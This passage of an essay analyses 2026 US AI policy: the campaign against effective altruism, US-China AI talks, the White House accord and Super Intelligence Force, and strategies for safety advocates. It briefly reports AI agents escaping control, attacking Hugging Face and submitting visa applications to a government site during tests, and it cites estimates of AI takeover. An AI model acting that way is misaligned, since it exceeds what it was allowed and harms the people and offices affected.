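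Some officials wanted to do more but did not want to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, described "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He also said that technology executives called Trump to complain when they heard of a possible new policy, and that the policy would then be changed or dropped.

In mid-September the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Effective altruists were an easy target, since 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left and their average age was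 32. The administration also feared that slower AI development would hurt the stock market, which AI companies' shares had driven up.

The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks began.

### Talks with China

Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington at the end of September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

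The plan for a dialogue between China and the US predates the attack on Hugging Face, the scientists' letter and Amodei's essay, though any of them may have made the governments more willing to set up the incident channel. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reports that China confirmed a formal dialogue in May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, and that both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. By July, sources expected a meeting in September under Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Paul Triolo, the critic of export controls, predicted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports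 that the first session took place within the trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit.

In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November.

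Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it always under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This could be the most important result of the talks, but none of the written statements released afterwards included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war were still lacking. Without them, it is hard to know which decisions the two leaders meant.

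That same week the Commerce Department tightened scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was running the safety talks while it helped tighten the chip controls. China threatened countermeasures.

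In July, a commentator named Chen told Asia Times that Trump's overture was a tactic for the November midterm elections, and that Washington's strategy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote. The timing of the new rule fits his prediction, but the continuing talks fit it less well, since Trump had no election to win when he went to Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes the new restrictions to divisions within the administration.

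### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

An executive order issued the same day adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI of every kind. AI safety writers had long used the term only for a system far smarter than people. The White House said China had agreed to use the term too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua still called the technology artificial intelligence in its report on the November meeting.

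Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report, so its deadline is around the beginning of February 2027.

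The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists committees on incident reporting and response, protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study risks from cyberattacks, biology and the control of models. Clayton said the meeting had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

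The most substantial item on the Force's agenda is whether to legally require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports this, citing the Force's charter, which also calls for a study of the possible costs of excessive regulation. Published accounts give the Force's members, committees and deadline, but no budget. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Its main known task for now is to write a report, though Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat".

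The Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its stated purpose is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That has little to do with AI systems that escape control.

### Whether the warnings backfired

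Hostile language that supports the charge of backlash is easy to find, and some of the people who used it now have a say over policy. Michael is a vice chair of the Force, and Pete Hegseth is a member. David Sacks leads the president's science advisers and will therefore oversee the study of AI's risks. He had dismissed Coxon's warnings as a media operation "designed to scare the public". A study he oversees may well rate the risks lower than one under another chair would.

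It is harder to name a measure that the administration dropped because of the warnings. It had already cancelled Biden's testing rules at the start of 2025. Early in the summer of 2026, after the spring's alarm over Mythos, Trump set up a voluntary 30-day safety review for new models, which remained in place during the attacks on effective altruism. The accord came two weeks after the Pentagon's slogan. Some of the hostility also predates the summer's appeals, since Hegseth attacked effective altruism in February when he announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The best argument that the warnings backfired concerns laws that Congress might otherwise have passed. If the attacks turned Republicans against rules they had begun to consider, the damage would not appear in a list of the administration's actions. But Garcia's account suggests that executives' phone calls could have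 stopped new policies even without a campaign against effective altruism.

In the libertarian magazine Reason on 22 September, Matthew Petti wrote that the safety movement does harm when governments listen to it. In his view, many researchers at the leading laboratories and the people who fear their work share an almost religious belief that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity, and so want to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He argued that if governments banned uncontrolled research, the public would understand less about what AI can do and would lack the tools to defend itself against misuse. He also blamed this belief for strange design choices that make AI harder to control.

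Petti's main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios written by members of the AI safety community. In the hopeful one, the US government forces the laboratories to consolidate under presidential control and pressures China into putting advanced computers under international control. A benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Petti finds this nearly as alarming as the scenario in which humanity loses. Describing this future doesn't mean recommending it, but the example shows how readily some people in the community imagine safety and concentrated power arriving together.

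So far Washington has not restricted research in the way Petti fears. The 30-day review exempts open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and Sanger and Volz count this among its loopholes. The exemption may not last, since Clayton has warned that people can use such models for "nefarious" purposes. Petti's concern about transparency has more support. The White House had already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the reporting system that the Force is considering would inform federal agencies and companies, with no promise to inform the public. But the push to give security officials more say over testing came from inside the administration, so the evidence does not show that the safety movement caused the secrecy.

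Petti also questions whether AI could outperform people at every kind of task, and whether greater intelligence would be enough to override human will. These are good reasons to doubt Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, but they matter less to the case for reporting break-ins, because break-ins have already happened.

Defenders of the warnings can reply that the same few weeks brought outside audits and talks with China, two things the administration had shown little interest in when it took office. The warnings more plausibly led to the audits than to the talks, which the two governments had been planning since May. Amodei asked for outside evaluators on 12 September, Altman agreed, and 17 days later both their companies signed an accord that calls for an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something similar without the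 government.

### Promises and binding rules

Officials' statements are poor evidence for either side because they change with the audience. During the week of the Shenzhen summit, Fox News reported that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI. At the summit, he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". What the government has ordered anyone to do and what it has paid for are better evidence.

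By that test, the government has put most of its authority behind adoption and competition. In June Trump signed a memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also requires officials to ensure that the systems they deploy are robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. This is a real safety duty, although it applies to systems that agencies have already been told to adopt faster. The November chip rule is also binding, but the accord and the 30-day review are voluntary, and the understanding on military decisions is unwritten.

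The Common Dreams opinion piece *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that if American leaders really believed losing to China in AI would end Western civilisation, they would have spent more of the September summit on AI and less on trade. It concludes that technology executives and officials use the Chinese threat mainly to justify an unpopular programme of building data centres. If so, that would weaken the *persuasion* charge, since advocates cannot have convinced officials of something the officials only pretend to believe. But governments often put off their most difficult subjects, so the short time spent on AI is not much evidence of what either leader thinks.

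A law requiring incident reports would be the clearest sign that the warnings, or the events behind them, had led to more than statements. The midterms may have made such a law more likely. Engadget refers to newly elected Democratic majorities, and Democrats had proposed a select committee on AI if they retook the House. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to go much further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Any such law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

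Ansari was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Even Wang, who had promoted the race with China when he ran Scale AI and helped start the talk about it, was now giving such warnings.

### Rogue agents as the cause

The summer's incidents may explain the official response better than anything the advocates said. When Clayton explained in October why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent it from happening again. "If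 your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites. People can object to a company's software interfering with a government office without accepting any theory of superintelligence.

Sanger and Volz recall an earlier case in which Washington acted on a small risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the government had to respond even to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Hubinger's estimate for AI is more than ten times as high, but officials seem to have taken the 1% risk seriously because terrorists had just killed thousands of Americans.

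Congress is a partial exception. Sanger and Volz report that until early September many lawmakers associated AI mainly with unpopular data centres, although the attack on Hugging Face had been public since July. Coxon's resignation then prompted a burst of statements and proposals for investigations. Warnings and incidents reinforced each other. Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the attack as a sign of what could happen without action, and the resignation drew more attention because readers already knew that agents had got loose.

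The content of the response still suggests that the incidents prompted it. The Force is considering how companies should report hacking, how to protect infrastructure and who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Published accounts of its work include nothing about slowing AI development, which the scientists and Amodei had asked for.

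## What strategies the critics and defenders recommend

Advocates and their critics give very different advice on how to deal with officials who want AI more than they fear it. In a hypothetical case, a legislature's defence committee asks an adviser from an AI safety organisation to brief it on a new AI model that finds flaws in military software faster than the armed forces' own specialists. The members want to know how powerful the model is, whether China will soon have one like it, and whether the government should buy it. The adviser believes that later models of this kind could escape human control.

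### Stop buying time

Landau-Taylor would tell the adviser to give up on delay. He thinks nobody knows when AGI will arrive, or whether governments will be more competent by then. He believes institutions alternate between short bursts of renewal and long periods of decay, and AGI could come in this cycle or many cycles from now. Delaying it by five years could therefore push it into a worse period as easily as a better one. He would rather see worried people improve institutions in general, which would be worthwhile even if AGI never comes. He wants officials to understand the fields they regulate, universities to get rid of fraud, and technology companies to be run by engineers who know how their products are made.

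The adviser would then explain what the model does and admit that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, but would not ask for restrictions. The adviser would mostly try to persuade the committee to hire engineers who could check the next briefing. Members would not be told that AI will decide the future, but they would also not hear what the adviser most fears.

This advice assumes that general competence matters more than anything specific to AI, and that a few thousand worried people can increase it. Landau-Taylor offers little support for the second assumption. If American decline is as deep as he says, reversing it looks at least as hard as slowing one industry. A competent government also isn't necessarily cautious. The Manhattan Project was very well run. If he is right that a government convinced of AI's power will build it, a more competent government may build it sooner.

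A reader of Landau-Taylor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made the best case for delay, arguing that dangerous AI will probably do visible damage before it can threaten everyone, so slower development leaves more time to correct mistakes after each warning. Officials would only have to react when something goes wrong, which they could do without becoming wiser.

### Refuse to describe a race

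Futerman thinks the adviser should warn the committee, but should do so as a member of a community that can influence how states see AI. In *Against Aschenbrenner* he points to scientists who had some success in presenting the ozone hole and nuclear winter as dangers to everyone. The atomic physicists failed, partly because they began campaigning only after the Manhattan Project, when they had lost much of their access. People worried about AI have started earlier, have more money and already hold influential posts. He also expects their task to be easier than that of climate scientists, since a moratorium on AGI would affect far fewer people than drastic cuts in emissions, and the leading companies have already said publicly that their products might endanger humanity.

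Under this strategy, the adviser would describe the model's successors as a danger to both Americans and Chinese people. If asked about China, the adviser would give the facts about Chinese models but refuse to present China as the main threat. The adviser could still recommend protecting the model from theft, because Futerman thinks governments can improve cybersecurity through ordinary politics, without declaring an emergency.

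A defence committee is unlikely to welcome this, since its job is to protect one country, and it might invite a more enthusiastic adviser next time. Futerman concedes that the national framing may be easier to sell, but quotes an anonymous scholar's verdict on Aschenbrenner: "He had a choice between making a large impact and making a positive one." He has some sympathy for the objection that there may be too little time, but replies that governments took only a year to draw up and negotiate the 1946 plan for atomic energy. That plan failed, so it doesn't show that governments can reach an agreement.

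Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, is stricter about what advocates should leave unsaid. In May 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused the Trump administration of throwing away America's lead by selling chips to Gulf states, cutting support for nuclear power and discouraging skilled immigrants. Zvi (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, said he disagreed with putting the race ahead of human survival, but thought a government that had chosen to race should at least try to win.

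In a comment under the post, Ngo called this a common mistake in the AI safety community and named it "jumping down the slippery slope". He said that people who think in abstractions see a situation sliding towards a bad outcome, then get annoyed with anyone who doesn't go along with it. He admitted to feeling a similar irritation when a kind shopkeeper charges less than the market price. He also cited *Situational Awareness* and some safety researchers' tests of what models can do as examples. He asked why, if a race is bad, people should help the racers correct their mistakes. He ended with an old joke about an engineer who is about to die under a jammed guillotine and tells the executioners how to fix it.

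Another commenter, orthonormal, replied that Zvi was only showing what follows from a premise he rejects. Zvi thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon, but he wanted to persuade people who disagree that they too should support limits on chip exports. The logic is sound, and speakers often have to argue from their listeners' premises. But an official may follow the advice on chips and forget the objection to racing.

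Ngo's criticism applies only if such advice helps the race. A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought American blunders were good if they slowed the United States without giving the resources to someone who would use them to build AGI. He would rather have three more years before AGI than bet on American companies being more careful. But he granted that a later ban would be easier to enforce if Western countries kept control of the chips. The same export rule might therefore speed up a race now and make one easier to stop later, so Ngo's principle does not settle whether an advocate should support it.

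The principle is also awkward for an adviser with a client. Suppose the committee's plan for buying the model will waste a year. An adviser who followed Ngo would not offer to fix it. But keeping quiet would hide something relevant from the people who had asked for help, and they would be unlikely to trust the adviser again if they found out. It would be more honest to tell the committee beforehand that the briefing will cover the model's dangers and not how to buy it.

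### Argue that safety costs little

The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander accepts the premise of a race with China for the sake of argument, but argues that safety rules would barely affect it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which amounted to a lead of one or two years. He then estimated that the tests required by current safety bills would cost a company $25 million. For comparison, he put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, at $5 million and $15 million. OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion or more to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at the laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the true cost closer to 1%.

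He added another 1% for what advocates were likely to want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs 2% more, the advantage falls from 10 to about 9.8 (10 / 1.02).

Alexander compared this with the effect of selling chips to China, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In 2026, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and about 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If the US government allowed sales of advanced chips to China, that could fall to about twice as much. He therefore thought that people who opposed safety rules because of China but supported chip sales had their priorities backwards. He added that some safety rules might even help the United States, since security that stops an AI system from escaping also keeps out Chinese spies.

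Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* he argued that compliance slows a whole organisation far more than its direct cost suggests. Facebook's legal department employs about 2,000 of its 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thought it slowed the company by much more than that. He also argued that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after 11 September 2001, and that China's leaders might change their minds about AGI and quickly redirect money towards it.

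Krishnan listed five unknowns, including how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control. If each has four possible settings, there are 1,024 possible futures, and he thought Alexander's argument held in only some of them. He did not oppose all regulation, and thought testing models before release could be useful. He wanted advocates to defend particular rules and say which futures they were preparing for.

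Krishnan's objection weakens Alexander's estimate more than it weakens his comparison. If the rules delayed every new American model by a month, they would use up 4% to 8% of a lead of one or two years. That is several times Alexander's figure but still small compared with a fall in the computing advantage from tenfold to twofold.

This argument can persuade only officials who resist safety rules because they sincerely fear losing to China. Alexander suspects that many critics don't sincerely fear this, and that the safety movement is just "a convenient villain" for them. The argument also doesn't support expensive measures. Someone who has told a committee that safety is acceptable because it costs 2% will find it hard to ask later for a global slowdown.

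The adviser would tell the committee to require testing before the armed forces use the model, explain that testing would not endanger the country's lead, and urge the committee to block chip sales to China. A defence committee would probably welcome this briefing more than any other, because it supports what members already want to do. They could accept all of it without worrying about losing control of AI.

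### Find allies when access runs out

Advisers may also find that politicians no longer listen to them. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025), Leicht argued that advocates had lost the advantage that made them effective in 2023. At that time, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed explanations from experts, who could recommend policies as they explained. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met safety advocates repeatedly before he set up the AI Safety Institute and hosted the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and their aides could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the California safety bill that failed in 2024.

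The experts were therefore becoming ordinary lobbyists, but without much of what makes lobbyists powerful. Leicht noted that voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but didn't list the subject among their priorities. Republicans associated AI safety with the Democrats, who had neither campaigned on it nor done much to defend it. The two parties sometimes pass cheap, obscure measures without a public fight, but many safety proposals were too costly for that.

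Leicht warned advocates against "poisoned wins", such as alliances with environmentalists who oppose data centres or workers who fear automation, because opponents would then blame the safety movement for everything its allies did. He also thought that relabelling safety as security would fool nobody unless advocates gave up some of their old demands, and he asked whether they would have to drop their worries about militarisation and races. A month later, in his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, he denied that AI's move into national security was inevitable. He had asked what advocates would have to give up to win Republican support, but he did not recommend giving it up.

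Others want a much broader coalition. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI with or without the AI safety community, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. He wants advocates to ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, data centres and harm to children. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, while a network of pro-industry political committees claimed to have raised $140 million. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) proposes opposition to the concentration of wealth and power as a cause that could unite such groups.

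Leicht has argued against this since September 2025, when he published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He fears that a popular movement would abandon the issue of extinction and squander the experts' credibility. Transformer cites a poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Both men can use the poll, because it suggests that the issue needs allies to reach Congress at all and that those allies would have little reason to fight for it there. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also observes that striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence have little in common.

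Popular campaigns can also provoke officials, who can use a campaigner's words to portray advocates as dangerous. The Center for AI Safety hired a campaigner, John Sherman, and parted with him about two weeks later, after a recording surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. According to Transformer, he said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

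An effective coalition must also be able to compromise. In mid-2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strictest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and funded CAISI, the American testing office, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the draft, although it offered real gains for safety. They may have been right to hold out for a better deal. But a coalition that also includes unions and opponents of data centres would find any such bargain even harder to accept, because each group would have its own reason to refuse.

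These disagreements would change how the adviser prepares. McCoy's adviser might bring a shipyard union and a group of parents, and talk about what voters in the members' districts fear. Leicht's adviser would come alone, would already have decided which old demand to drop, and would turn down an offer to add safety language to an unpopular bill. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 LessWrong post by an advocate, recommends supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties, and calls the push for Biden's one-party executive order careless. An adviser who followed that rule would find a sponsor from each party on the committee before recommending anything. This is the most direct protection against backlash that anyone proposes, but it gives each party a veto.

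### Offer work that officials already want

Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, doesn't think advocates have to wait for a coalition. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, published by Transformer in November 2025, suggests measures that reduce the danger and also serve goals officials already have. Governments could fund AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would help against engineered diseases. They could also pay for testing bodies that show ministers where the technology is going, and prepare for an emergency such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks on power or water systems. Meanwhile, advocates would keep making the case for safety and have draft laws ready for when governments' interest returned.

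She insists that the other benefits be real, because she thinks it wrong to disguise a safety measure as something else. So the adviser could propose an exercise simulating criminals using a stolen copy of the model to attack a port, and a small team to test later models. If a member asked whether such systems might escape human control, the adviser would say yes, but the case for the exercise would not depend on that risk.

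The strategy relies on governments being able to use capacity built for one purpose for another, as Britain did when Mythos appeared. But officials decide how to use the capacity they fund, as CAISI's competitive duties show. If a team tells a defence committee early what a model can do, the committee also learns what might be worth buying. The adviser could make the team's results harder to misuse by stating in every report what the tests did not cover, such as whether the model is fit to choose targets.

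### Name the danger and keep repeating it

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, believes advocates talk too little about what worries them. In his mid-2026 LessWrong post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he argues that useful measures already exist, such as reporting incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments don't require them, he says, because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, and he would like equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher.

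He cites a February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. The survey is evidence that others in the field share his view, but not that officials would respond as he hopes. He acknowledges that his own organisation does the work he wants more people to fund.

Segerie's account of advocates' silence is more persuasive. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, because the organisations feared that officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

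Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader used an AI model to check them and found that 108, about 7%, raised loss of control or similar concerns in other words. The word search had therefore understated how many submissions raised such concerns, but when Segerie looked again, he found only about nine that clearly discussed extinction or human disempowerment.

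He thinks advocates need to repeat themselves because single conversations have so little effect. In one experiment, even ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and a minister's chief of staff has many other things to think about. The adviser would tell the committee plainly that later models might escape control and that their makers don't claim to know how to prevent it. The adviser would then ask for mandatory incident reports and independent tests, come back the next month, and encourage other experts to say the same thing. Using a similar approach, one campaigner in Canada formed a cross-party group of members of parliament and prompted hearings on superintelligence.

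Segerie uses estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies continue much as they do now, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to 19%, which is still less than half the risk without an agreement. These are one person's guesses about what an agreement might achieve, and they don't address how likely more advocacy is to produce one.

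Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, worries that acting early will lock in bad rules. Segerie replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could accept Segerie's reasoning and still agree with Ball.

In *On Pessimization*, an essay Segerie discusses, Ngo argues that when advocates raise awareness without concrete proposals, people respond by racing to build AI and founding new laboratories like OpenAI. This should trouble even people who share Segerie's fears. Segerie partly agrees, but says that advocates now have specific requests, which is an improvement on the awareness campaign of 2013. Still, the first two of the five points he most wants policymakers to understand are that superintelligence is possible and that it is near. An official who accepts only those two has a reason to start a crash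 programme.

Segerie grades officials on a ladder that runs from knowing that serious people are worried to championing safety. It omits officials who become convinced of AI's power and want to build it first. He also proposes to judge advocacy by how many minds it moves, which would not record the direction. Yet he writes from his own experience that after Mythos, the European Union saw a strong push for sovereignty, and safety seemed to fall even lower among governments' priorities. The model's abilities had produced that reaction, and an alarming briefing about those abilities could do the same.

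### What each strategy protects against

One LessWrong reader of Landau-Taylor's essay doubted that a single safety plan was possible or even desirable when so much is uncertain. Several of these strategies can be combined. The adviser could propose an emergency exercise, find a sponsor from each party and still tell the committee about loss of control. But an adviser who has promised that safety rules won't cost the country its lead cannot easily add that there should be no race. Nobody has tried these strategies on similar committees and compared the results, so the entries below are judgements based on how each strategy would work.

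| Strategy | Guards against | Leaves open or worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Landau-Taylor: improve institutions and stop seeking delay | Persuasion and backlash, because the adviser makes no dramatic claims and asks for no restrictions | Leaves instrument and cover open; a more capable state could run a military programme better |
| Futerman and Ngo: engage, but refuse to argue for or assist a race | Persuasion to race, and instrument | Leaves cover open; may worsen backlash among officials who think the adviser is soft on China |
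| Alexander: show that safety costs little in the race | Backlash from officials who fear losing to China | Worsens persuasion by accepting the race, and instrument by promoting export controls; leaves cover open |
| McCoy: build a popular coalition | Cover, if allies object to military or police uses | Worsens backlash if allies are unpopular or extreme; leaves persuasion open |
| Leicht: save political influence and change the agenda before the label | Backlash | Leaves persuasion and cover open; worsens instrument if advocates buy support with competitive policies |
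| Whittlestone: do technical and preparedness work that officials already want | Backlash, and persuasion in part, because the case doesn't rest on AI being decisive | Worsens cover if officials treat narrow tests as general approval; leaves instrument open |
| Segerie: put advocacy ahead of research and name the danger | Cover, because the adviser says openly what nobody can yet control | Worsens persuasion if officials believe in the power but not the danger; may worsen backlash; leaves instrument open |
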